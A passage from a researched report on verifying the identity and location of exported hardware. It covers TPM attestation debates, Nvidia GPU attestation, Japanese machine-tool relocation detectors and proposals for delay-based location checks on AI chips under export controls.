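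The companies replied that attestation was voluntary, as the US government had said of Clipper. An owner could decline to attest, or turn the TPM off. Schoen thought this choice would mean little if banks and other services insisted on attestation. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) told Intel that its proposed good practices were useful but could not prevent abuse, even if people had to opt in. EFF (2004) made a similar case to the Trusted Computing Group, warning of a shift in the balance of power within the PC.

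Schoen proposed a compromise called Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it sign an inaccurate description of its software. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen acknowledged that game companies would no longer be able to use attestation to stop cheating, and that researchers could not rely on it when they ran calculations on strangers' computers.

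According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the companies resisted the idea. An alternative was to leave attestation accurate and regulate its misuse. A 2003 post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) compared the two approaches without choosing between them. It suggested that lawyers might prefer regulation and technologists Owner Override. It also noted that misuse would be hard to regulate because a company could present an anti-competitive restriction as a security measure.

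### Proving a chip is genuine without identifying it

A permanent key in every TPM would also have let websites track a computer from one site to another, as critics had feared the Pentium III's serial number would. The key would have worked better for tracking than the serial number because nobody could fake it.

The group's first solution was an intermediary that would check the permanent key and then certify a temporary one. But the intermediary had to take part in every transaction, and it could still expose the owner by sharing its records with a website. In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a method without this weakness. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for the TPM (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008, *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*).

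An issuer first checks that the TPM is genuine and gives it a credential for a secret number that only the TPM holds. When a website later requests proof, the TPM proves mathematically that it has a valid credential, without revealing the credential or the secret number. This shows the website's operator that the TPM is genuine, but not which TPM it is.

When a website needs to recognise a returning visitor, the TPM can calculate a pseudonym from its secret number f and a base b, which it derives from the website's name. In simplified form, the pseudonym is the remainder after dividing b^f by a large prime p.

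Suppose that p is 23 and the TPM's secret is 7. If a bank's base is 2, then 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If a game company's base is 3, then 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2. The bank sees 13 on every visit and the game company sees 2, but they cannot tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same computer. If the TPM uses a new random base each time, even the bank cannot link one visit to the next. Anyone could find the secret by trial and error with numbers this small, so real systems use far larger ones. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* says that users can choose whether a particular verifier may link their signatures.

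The pseudonyms also help to exclude compromised TPMs. If somebody publishes the secret number 7, the bank can calculate the matching pseudonym, 13, and reject it. As with a revoked certificate, this works only once the compromise is known.

Anonymity was hard to get right. Researchers found a privacy flaw in the original scheme and proposed a repair. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, later reported "severe shortcomings" in how version 2.0 of the TPM standard supported anonymous attestation, including errors in the published security proofs.

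Export enforcement needs almost the opposite of anonymity, because BIS has to match each chip to a licence. If a licence covered 1,000 accelerators and their replies were fully anonymous, a single chip could answer 1,000 times without BIS knowing. Fixed pseudonyms would let BIS count 1,000 different chips, but it could not match them to the licence or find out which reseller had handled the missing ones. An exporter could record each chip's pseudonym at the time of sale, but the pseudonym would then identify the chip to BIS just as a serial number does.

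Pseudonyms could still be useful if only BIS could make the match. A cloud company might accept BIS identifying its chips but not want competitors or suppliers to track them. The privacy interest is weaker than it was for PCs, though, because a list of the accelerators in a data centre reveals a company's equipment, not what a person reads or writes.

### Games, phones and cloud servers

The TPM became an international standard despite the dispute. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that many video games use the TPM to prevent cheating, as Schoen had expected. Google uses security hardware to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. On iPhones, Apple's security hardware allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which helps to deter theft. This is related to attestation, but the phone checks its own software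 rather than proving anything to someone else.

Wide use does not show how well these systems work. For example, the number of games that use TPMs does not measure how many cheats the TPMs stop. The iPhone has the best record of the three. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer's critique of proposals to put controls in AI chips, notes that Apple's Secure Enclave has largely held up against attack in recent years. Google has an easier task because it owns the machines it checks and wants accurate answers.

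Cloud customers have to check machines they don't own. Many server processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps the cloud company from seeing a customer's data while the processor works on it. Before sending the data, the customer can ask for a signed statement that the enclave is running the expected program.

A genuine statement does not always mean that the customer is connected to the genuine machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of the Technical University of Dresden found that a customer could verify a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none prevented this. The signatures were sound, but they did not show which machine the customer was connected to. The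 affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

### How an Nvidia GPU attests

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were the first commercial GPUs to offer attestation. Nvidia left many of the details undocumented, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from patents, published code and tests on an H100 system.

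Nvidia burns a unique device key into each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the GPU can access it. When the GPU starts, it combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key. The GPU signs reports with the attestation key and uses the device key to sign that key's certificate.

A verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the one on the computer. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If they are all valid, the GPU provides a signed report with 64 records, each containing a digital fingerprint of a component such as its firmware. The verifier compares these fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia, and a mismatch means the GPU is not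 in the expected state.

Nvidia later extended the system to servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, where attestation also covers the four switches that connect them. On the newer Blackwell chips, a customer can check the processor and the GPU together, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The GPU releases the keys for a protected session only if the check succeeds.

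Location checks can build on this system, because Nvidia already gives each of these GPUs an identity that it can confirm remotely. But A100s predate the system, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that it does not cover consumer cards. The paper adds that users have to trust Nvidia's keys and that the system does not show where a machine is.

Chips with honest owners can also fail the check. Nvidia warned customers that some Hopper GPUs that no one had compromised might fail attestation because they had repaired their own memory. It fixed the problem in a later driver version. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. Even a small error rate could create a lot of work for BIS. If one check in a thousand failed by mistake, checking 100,000 chips once would produce about 100 false alarms.

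### Extracted keys and the makers' responses

Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, including Intel and AMD server chips in work published in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers said the keys could also be used to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends partly on the processor's protected environment. The keys came from the processors, so the work does not show that anyone has extracted a device key from an Nvidia GPU. How much the work matters for location checks would depend on whether those checks also relied on the processor.

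Intel and AMD both replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research did not change its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD had also played down earlier work by researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, saying it required physical access to a server, which the researchers disputed, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*.

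Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to protect against. The objection is strong when a customer does not trust the cloud company, whose staff have physical access to the machines. The makers' position is more reasonable for a customer who trusts the company and worries about hackers or other customers. It helps BIS little, since a smuggler has the chip and can take as long as necessary to attack it.

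AMD has been more flexible than its formal position suggests. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced extra protections for several server processors from December 2025 in response to a different problem that required physical access, while still calling the problem outside the scope of the design. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company is building in protection against physical attacks, but apparently in its Versal reconfigurable chips and not its server processors.

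Physical attacks on the GPU itself may be harder. Gu and colleagues exclude the most sophisticated ones from their analysis of Nvidia's system, noting that modern packaging makes them difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The risk of losing about $50,000 of hardware on each attempt would matter more to a smuggler than to a government laboratory that could afford to lose a few chips while it learned how to extract the keys.

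### When the owner wants a false answer

Attestation is easiest when the person who has the machine wants an accurate answer. The table compares the main uses.

| Use | Who has the machine | Who checks it | Would the holder want a false answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own data centres | Google | Google | No |
| Rented cloud server | Cloud company | Customer | Only if the company or its staff are dishonest |
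| Game anti-cheat | Player | Game company | Yes, if the player is cheating |
| Location check on a smuggled AI chip | Smuggler or buyer | BIS, Nvidia or another verifier | Yes |

Game anti-cheat has the most in common with a location check, because in both cases the device's owner may be the adversary. But a cheating player stands to gain little from extracting a key, whereas one smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s was worth $120 million. Rohlf similarly argues that anyone trying to defeat controls on AI chips would invest far more than someone trying to unlock an iPhone. CNAS also warns that commercial security hardware is not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the device, and that makers would need to strengthen it considerably.

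Rohlf argues that the controls would have to be nearly perfect to provide long-term value. This standard seems too strict for location checks if each chip has its own key, because the cost of defeating the system then matters more than whether it can be defeated. Someone who wanted 2,400 missing chips to appear present would need 2,400 keys, and obtaining them might cost more than the chips were worth. As Rohlf also points out, a flaw shared by every chip would be much more serious, because an attacker who found it could cheaply use it on all of them. The makers might also struggle to fix it, since smugglers would have no reason to install an update.

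An owner can also stop a chip from replying. BIS would then have a reason to ask questions, but the silence would not prove diversion. O'Gara and colleagues note that some data centre operators may want to keep their systems off the internet for security.

Owner Override cannot settle this version of the dispute, because it would have let PC owners send inaccurate statements whenever they had a reason to, and a location check has to prevent that. But the objection behind Owner Override has carried over to AI chips. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that governments could extend hardware controls to any computing they found inconvenient. Vipra mainly discusses systems that can monitor what a chip does or shut it down, so the argument applies less directly to a check that reveals only a chip's identity and approximate location.

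Vipra's other concern, which also applies to location checks, was that foreign governments would have no way to rule out that American chips also contained hidden monitoring functions. Schoen had similarly asked in 2003 how owners could know that a security chip matched its published specification. Nvidia could help by documenting its system, so that researchers did not have to reconstruct it from patents and experiments. Buyers would still need a way to confirm that their chips matched the documents.

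## Machine tools that detect being moved, 1987 to 2026

Attestation can show which chip has replied, but not where it is. Japanese machine-tool makers began addressing a similar location problem in about 2007 by fitting their products with relocation detection, which stops a machine from working after it is moved until the maker unlocks it. Like a location check on AI chips, relocation detection is meant to keep exported equipment where its export licence allows. It is harsher than anything in the Chip Security Act, which would not require a kill switch.

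### Why machine tools need export licences

Machine tools cut or grind metal into shape. On a computer-controlled machine, each direction in which the tool or workpiece can slide or turn is called an axis. Coordinating several axes at once lets the machine cut complicated curves, such as those of propeller blades. Weapons makers need this precision as much as car makers do, so governments class the best machines as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives the example of machine tools that could make either cars or centrifuges for enriching uranium.

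Whether a machine needs a licence depends on what it can do and how accurately. The Japanese order listing controlled goods, in the version on the government website Japanese Law Translation, covers certain machines that can work metals, ceramics or composites and accept a controller for two or more axes. Positioning accuracy is how closely a machine reaches the position its program specifies, and makers may declare one figure for a whole model instead of testing every machine. Until METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2025) amended the guidance, makers were supposed to measure five machines and average the results for each axis. An unusually accurate machine could therefore escape control if the other four were less accurate. Makers had to recheck the figure every 18 months for an uncontrolled milling machine or lathe with a declared accuracy of 0.008 millimetres or finer.

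### Toshiba, Kongsberg and later cases

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped large propeller-milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. The most capable machines could coordinate nine axes. Japan and the NATO countries had agreed through a committee called CoCom not to sell such equipment to the Soviet bloc, so the exporters described it in their licence application as a simpler two-axis model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom in 1985, and the sale became public in 1987.

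American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. Analysts have disputed how much they helped, because the navy had begun this work before the machines arrived. The political damage was clearer. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such exports from three to five years. Two years after the scandal, Japanese industry gained a specialist body for export controls, the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC).

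Relocation detection would not have prevented the Toshiba sale, because the machines went straight to the shipyard that had ordered them and stayed there. The failure was in the check on the exporter's description.

A relocation detector is better suited to a later case. In 2006 Japanese police arrested executives of Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring instruments, over unlicensed exports to Malaysia and Singapore. International inspectors had found one of the company's measuring machines at a site connected with Libya's nuclear programme. Mitutoyo had also misrepresented how accurate its products were, so the licensing check failed again. But this machine was moved after delivery, and a working detector could have made it useless in Libya.

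By March 2007 METI was complaining of one suspected violation after another, although it had carried out 116 inspections the previous year. Its notice to exporters, *厳正な輸出管理の実施について* (2007), asked them to prevent diversion and unauthorised moves. The notice also praised some machine-tool companies, without naming them, for starting to introduce devices that detect relocation.

### The promises that buyers make

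Relocation detection backs up an older safeguard, the buyer's written promise. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) explains the three standard forms in two guides, *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) for users and *For local subsidiaries and local trading companies* (2024) for dealers. A user who signed a Statement of Assurance has to consult the exporter before sending the machine to another country. A Letter of Assurance also covers resale and any relocation. The End-Use Certificate, which the user addresses to METI, allows resale within the country if the seller explains the terms and the new buyer signs a certificate too. Users can replace an old Letter of Assurance with this certificate.

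The promises last until the user sells or scraps the machine. JMTBA (2024) warns that a user who breaks a promise may lose service even on machines not involved in the breach. METI can also ask the Japanese exporter to stop doing business with the dealer. When an owner wants to move or resell a machine, dealers have to find out where it is going and what the new user will do with it, according to JMTBA's *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024).

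All this depends on the owner asking first. Someone who intends to divert a machine will sign the form anyway, and an honest owner may forget a promise made 15 years earlier. Bankruptcy is worse, because the company that made the promise no longer exists and whoever sells its assets may never have seen the form.

### Law, licence conditions and company policy

Japanese exporters need a licence for a controlled machine, but the law does not generally require a relocation detector, although people often say it does. METI has mostly offered easier terms to exporters whose machines have one, and has made it a condition in one kind of sale.

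The easier terms began in November 2009. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a circular on advance consent, widened them the next year. If a machine had a detector, its user could move it within the same country without the exporter's prior consent, as long as nobody else gained ownership of it or the right to use it. In return, the maker had to guarantee that the device would reliably detect a move to another factory, building or floor and would stop the machine. The maker also had to keep the unlocking code secret and get the exporter's agreement before releasing it. Before agreeing, the exporter had to check that the user was not breaking its promise about what it would use the machine for.

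The concession was therefore smaller than it looks, because the user still needed the exporter's permission, though to restart the machine after a move rather than to move it. The change benefited METI, since a user can more easily move a machine without permission than run one that won't start.

In a stock sale, a maker ships machines to a dealer abroad before a final customer has ordered them, so METI has no final customer to check. In March 2014, METI added a condition to the Q&A on its website: it would approve stock sales to a group of destinations labelled "ro" only if the machines had relocation detectors. The group includes China, India and much of South-East Asia.

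In *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), CISTEC's machine-tool subcommittee asked METI to exempt Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam from the condition that machines sold from stock carry a relocation detector. Makers had already been selling from stock to these countries without one. The subcommittee accepted the condition for China and India, where the detector had made stock sales possible for the first time. METI had justified the condition by pointing to constant breaches of assurances on stock machines. The subcommittee replied that METI should punish the dealers responsible rather than burden all the honest ones.

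METI made another concession in its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), which made machines with relocation detectors bound for certain countries eligible for a bulk licence covering many shipments. The same reform tightened checks on machines less than 20 years old that are exported by anyone other than the maker. An exporter that relies on its own measurements to show that such a machine needs no licence must now confirm those measurements with the maker and notify METI.

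Some companies choose to go beyond all of this. Yamazaki Mazak, one of the largest Japanese makers, announced in December 2007 that it was putting detectors in every new machine (American Machinist, *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance*, 2007). DMG Mori, a Japanese-German group, equips all its machines with GPS-based devices, according to its *Export Control*. These policies cover machines that need no special licence, including ones that never leave the country of purchase.

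| Measure | Status in Japan |
|---|---|
| Licence to export a controlled machine tool | Required by law |
| Buyer's written assurance | Part of the licensing process |
| Detector on stock sales to "ro" destinations | Condition of approval from March 2014 |
| Detector on other controlled exports | Optional, in return for easier procedures |
| Detector on every machine | Company policy at Mazak and DMG Mori |

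### How the machine locks and unlocks

JMTBA's guide reproduces the warning plate that some machines carry. The plate says that the machine has a system to prohibit operation after a relocation or "a vibration beyond regulation", and that owners should contact the service office before moving it. The vibration threshold is a compromise, because a passing forklift might stop production if it is too low and a careful mover might not trigger it if it is too high.

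Mazak's machines need a new code after every move. Only the company can issue it, and the old code will not work again. DMG Mori also checks the location. Before a machine can start, export control staff register its intended GPS position and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading on site, which must match the registered position. The sensor in the machine detects that something has changed, and the employee then establishes where the machine is.

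A Taiwanese specification, *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), gives more detail on how relocation detection works. Taiwan's Precision Machinery Research and Development Center offers local machine tool makers two versions of the system, one that uses only software and one with a sensor.

The software version makes the machine display a square barcode and a warning three to six months after shipment, whether or not the machine has moved. The customer scans the code with a phone and fills in a form on the maker's website, which checks the phone's location and issues an unlocking number. If nobody enters the number within seven days, the machine locks. According to the specification, a phone's location does not prove the machine's, so someone the maker trusts has to visit, confirm where the machine is and enter the number personally.

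The other version has a sensor with its own backup power, so it keeps recording when the machine is switched off or being carried by lorry. It stores 30 days of data on acceleration, tilt and altitude. If the machine has travelled further than a set distance, the sensor signals the controller to lock the machine. To unlock it, a service engineer connects a laptop to the machine on site. The maker's staff in Taiwan check the laptop's position remotely, compare it with the distance the sensor recorded, and then unlock the machine and reset its location.

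Every one of these designs except Mazak's, as publicly described, requires someone to visit the machine. This is practical for machine tools, because a large one usually needs levelling and testing after a move, so a technician may be coming anyway. It would be far harder for AI chips, which a single smuggler can order by the thousand. The sensors also suit equipment that rarely moves. A milling machine may stay in one place for decades, but data-centre staff routinely take servers out for repair or replacement, and each removal would set off an alarm.

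### Owners who found out by moving a machine

Brian Papke, president of Mazak's American subsidiary, said that some potential customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors, but that fitting them was the right thing to do.

Other owners did not have this choice because they did not know their machines would detect being moved. Moody's Techdirt article, *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, described a machinists' forum discussion started by the owner of a milling machine from Mori Seiki (now part of DMG Mori). The owner had bought the machine outright, then discovered that moving it at all would shut it down until the manufacturer supplied a code. Based on the Japanese documents, a mixture of METI's incentives and company policy is a more likely explanation than the one Moody repeated from Boing Boing, that the US government required the lock to keep machines out of Iran.

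Relocation detection is a disclosed scheme, but a machine's owner may still not know about it. Makers have announced it to the trade press and put it on warning plates, and METI has published its rules. An owner can still miss it if the plate is gone or the first buyer sold the machine without mentioning the detector. JMTBA's guide is for owners of both new and used machines, and second-hand buyers have the most to lose because they have had no dealings with the maker before they need a code from it.

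Moody mainly objected that the detector limits an owner's rights, because a factory can normally decide where to put its equipment but now needs the manufacturer's agreement. Moody also reported that makers were using the locks to help repossess machines from customers who had fallen behind on lease payments. If so, this is function creep, since a debt has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. However, the claim came second-hand through Boing Boing, with no company or case identified.

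Downtime is the more practical complaint, because a machine earns nothing while its owner waits for a code. Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines* invites owners to register a move or a sale, after which the company will issue the password for "transfer detection". Its American phone line is open from 8:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and closed on holidays, so a factory that reorganises its workshop over a weekend may have to wait. JMTBA tells owners to consult the supplier even before moving a machine to escape a disaster. That advice is useless in a fire, though it is sensible when a flood is forecast days ahead.

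For as long as they keep the machine, owners also depend on its manufacturer to stay in business, retain its records and keep supporting old models. JMTBA advises anyone who cannot reach the supplier to try the manufacturer, but does not say what to do if the manufacturer has closed.

The makers' complaints to METI suggest that these costs are real. Respondents to a survey of CISTEC members said that a detector would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on price. Because METI restricted who could enter the password, companies without a local service network also had to send staff from Japan. The subcommittee said that Japanese makers already had a heavier burden than their European and American competitors in keeping track of machines after export. These companies were arguing for a lighter rule, so they had reason to exaggerate, but they probably did not invent the cost of sending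 staff from Japan.

DMG Mori argues that checks before export are not enough, because a third party may acquire a machine through an unauthorised sale or after the owner goes bankrupt. That argument is strong for an accurate five-axis machine in a country with weak controls, but much weaker for a simple machine being moved across a workshop in Ohio. METI's 2010 circular asked makers to detect only moves off the original floor, so a lock that responds to any movement does more than the circular asked. However, Mazak's insistence on "no exceptions" does prevent a buyer from avoiding the detector by ordering a less sensitive model or giving a harmless address.

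### Western machines in Russian arms factories

Russia's war against Ukraine has been the largest public test of controls on machine tools. Ukrainian intelligence has identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian plants. About 80 per cent of them probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and the other 280 or so after it.

This is weaker evidence against relocation detection than it first appears, because a machine can reach a Russian arms plant in several ways, and a detector is relevant to only some of them.

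| How the machine came to be there | What a detector could have done |
|---|---|
| The maker lawfully sold it to the plant | Nothing, because the machine is where it should be |
| A buyer in a third country resold it to Russia | Stopped it, if it had a detector and nobody unlocked it |
| It had no detector | Nothing |
| It had a detector, but someone got it running after an unauthorised move | This is a failure of the scheme |

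Lawful sales probably account for many of the 1,120. Russian factories bought Western equipment openly for years, and a detector cannot register changes in the customer's products or in the law after delivery. But the European Union banned dual-use exports to Russian military users in 2014, so some of the machines that arrived before 2022 may have been sold illegally, through front companies or under false descriptions.

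Resale through third countries became more important once governments blocked direct exports. Japan's ban on exports to Russia now covers controlled machine tools. METI's *ウクライナ情勢に関する外国為替及び外国貿易法に基づく措置について* (2025) announced a ban on exports to 11 more organisations, of which two were Russian military-related bodies and nine were in countries other than Russia and Belarus.

Many of the machines cannot have had detectors, because machine tools last for decades and Japanese makers only began installing detectors in about 2007. There is no sign that most makers elsewhere followed them. Taiwan tightened its controls in February 2024 after the Washington Post reported that a few Taiwanese companies had sold $20 million of equipment that reached Russian arms makers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan says it has tightened export controls* (2024). The government then added 77 items to its list of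 machine tools restricted for Russia and Belarus, Focus Taiwan reported. Taiwan's specification for detectors dates from December 2024, too late for the machines in the Post's report.

Trade figures do not isolate the detectors' effect either. Kulakova, in *Sanctioned South Korean Equipment Worth $3.7M Appears at Moscow Arms Expo*, reported that more than $3.7 million of precision manufacturing equipment from South Korea reached Russia in 2024 and 2025. But that total includes cutting tools, consumable parts that would not carry a detector. Ukrainian intelligence's open database, as summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, likewise includes items such as a coating line and a saw for cutting silicon wafers. Zayakin (2025), in *Yen don't stink*, reported that a Japanese firm's machine sales to Russia had surged during the war. A motion sensor cannot solve the problem of sales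 arranged for delivery to Russia, which, much like Toshiba Machine's, are a matter for licensing and sanctions.

So the scheme failed only with machines that had a detector, were moved without permission and now work. These are somewhere among the roughly 280 later arrivals and an unknown number of earlier ones, and there could be dozens or very few. Ukraine does not count them separately, and could not do so without the makers' help, because only the makers know which serial numbers had detectors and whether anyone obtained a code. The remedy would also depend on how a machine came to be running again. A better lock would help if an intruder had defeated the old one, but not if a dealer had obtained a code with a false story.

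### Breaches that came to light

Some evidence suggests that detectors catch unauthorised moves. In October 2021 the machine-tool makers' association (JMTBA) and CISTEC wrote to METI about machines that users had moved, resold or re-exported in breach of an assurance, but that could not cut anything because the detector had locked them. In their letter, *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), they asked METI not to treat these cases as breaches. The exporter would instead apply for consent in the ordinary way and attach three photographs, showing the whole machine, its locked screen and its serial number. The request suggests that such cases had occurred, but the two bodies gave no numbers.

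They said that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of assurances in Japan, and called this deeply worrying. This was seven years after METI made detectors a condition of some stock sales, but the high share may partly reflect the detectors' success in exposing breaches. An ordinary machine keeps working after its owner moves it without permission, so the exporter may never find out, whereas the owner of a machine that has locked has to call the maker and explain. Comparing breaches before and after a maker introduced detectors would therefore be misleading, because detectors change how many breaches people find out about.

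The letter's central argument was that a locked machine poses no security risk because nobody can use it to make anything. That is true only while it stays locked, and whoever has the machine in the wrong country may have years to find a way to start it. METI can ask for its return only if it knows where the machine has gone. The three photographs would have shown METI which machine it was and that it was locked, but not where it was.

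## How a chip's location can be checked: proposals and tests, 2024 to 2026

Machine-tool makers usually confirm a machine's location by sending someone to it, but BIS could not do this for every exported AI chip. Proposals since 2024 have therefore concentrated on delay-based (or ping-based) location verification, in which a trusted server times a signed reply from the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a detailed early case for this method. IAPS thought chip companies could introduce it cheaply through software, probably without changing the chips.

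### From a delay to a distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge, as in any attestation, and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air and about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre.

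If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away at fibre speed. If part of the route used radio links, which can be faster than fibre, the limit is 600 km. Southern China is about 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there in either case. The table gives the limits for other reply times.

| Reply time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at light speed | Does it rule out a place 2,000 km away? |
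|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 ms | 80 km | 120 km | Yes |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 32 ms | 3,200 km | 4,800 km | No |

The measured time also includes the chip's own work. If signing took 1 millisecond, a chip right beside the server could appear to be 100 km away. Internet routes are often indirect too, so the distance limit is usually much larger than the true distance. Because congestion varies, a server can send several challenges and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to prove that the chip is close.

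### What a fast reply proves

A fast reply shows that the device holding the key is within the distance limit, but not exactly where. The area within 400 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. BIS could therefore rule out China without knowing whether the chip was in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

More landmark servers can narrow down a chip's location. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are a little over 300 km apart. If a chip replied to servers in both cities within 2 milliseconds, it would be within 200 km of each at fibre speed, so it would have to be somewhere between them, in neither city. A slow reply to the Kuala Lumpur server would not show that the chip was outside that city, because many things can slow a reply. To prove with a single server in Singapore that a chip was there, BIS would need a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, which would put the chip within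 20 km of the server.

IAPS therefore distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still has unsolved problems, and showing that it is not in a restricted country. Detecting smuggling requires only the second, easier task, and IAPS thought this capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The task is harder near a restricted country's border. At a data centre 100 km from the Chinese border, even a landmark server in the same building would need to receive the chip's reply within 1 millisecond to rule out China, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. For chips near such borders, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite connections might give the necessary accuracy.

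An owner can delay a reply, which makes a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. This helps BIS, because someone with a chip in China would want it to seem closer to Singapore than it is.

However, that protection applies only to the strict limit. Many location systems estimate distance from typical internet speeds, because the strict limit often leaves a very large area. If a server assumes that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond because local routes are indirect, it would place a chip with a 4-millisecond round trip 200 km away, when the chip could be 400 km away on a direct fibre route. O'Gara and colleagues warn that unusually fast connections can make these estimates wrong. In Singapore the strict limit is probably good enough, since 2,000 km leaves ample room for slow routes. Near a border, BIS might have to choose between an estimate that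 someone could manipulate and a strict limit that proves very little.

### Landmark servers and the chip registry

The limit will be wrong if the landmark server's recorded position is wrong or someone has interfered with its clock, even if nobody has touched the chip. Using many servers makes a single error easier to notice. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a timing protocol meant to work even when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest. The protocol is intended for networks such as blockchains, some of which reward people for having computers in particular places and so give them a reason to lie about where their computers are.

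The estimated number of servers needed depends on the goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats IAPS's figure of "several dozen". AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide, and notes that operators could rent servers from cloud companies instead of building them.

Published cost estimates also differ. In 2024 IAPS expected a scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, in a report published by IAPS, cite the same study for a cost of under $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. These estimates may describe networks of different sizes. The higher figures would fit 500 servers at $5,000 to $25,000 each a year, and a network meant only to detect smuggling could be much smaller. Even $12.5 million would buy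 only about 250 H100s at the $50,000 each that one smuggler's customer was to pay.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD run the servers, and that exporters or users start a check when BIS asks for one. This would spare BIS the work, but the company that sold a chip would control the evidence of whether the buyer had diverted it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private arrangement for devices with a well-protected security processor. The device would contact a landmark server without identifying itself, work out its own location and then sign only a limited statement, such as that it was in a permitted area. BIS would learn less about the customer but would depend more on the device's security, because the device would do the timing.

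To interpret a reply, BIS also needs to know where the chip is supposed to be. IAPS and several other groups have proposed a chip registry, a central list that might record each chip's identifier, its buyer and where the buyer installed it. BIS has no such list. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are at a site today. They would like the registry to cover sales between foreign companies, but doubt that every re-exporter and government would cooperate. Gaps in the registry could make honest buyers look suspicious, because a chip lawfully resold from Malaysia to Thailand would appear to be missing from Malaysia if the registry had no record of the sale.

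### When a chip does not answer

A chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because shell companies often re-export chips soon after importing them, before anyone installs them at the declared destination. Semiconductor Engineering describes an older solution, which was expensive and open to abuse. Employees watched the chips being made, followed them to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate.

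A chip may also be silent for an innocent reason. It may be in a box, broken, switched off for maintenance or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs in which the operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a company with 2,400 chips would replace about 11 a year because of hardware faults alone, so one silent chip is weak evidence of smuggling. BIS would have a much better reason to send an inspector if all 2,400 went silent in the same week or never replied.

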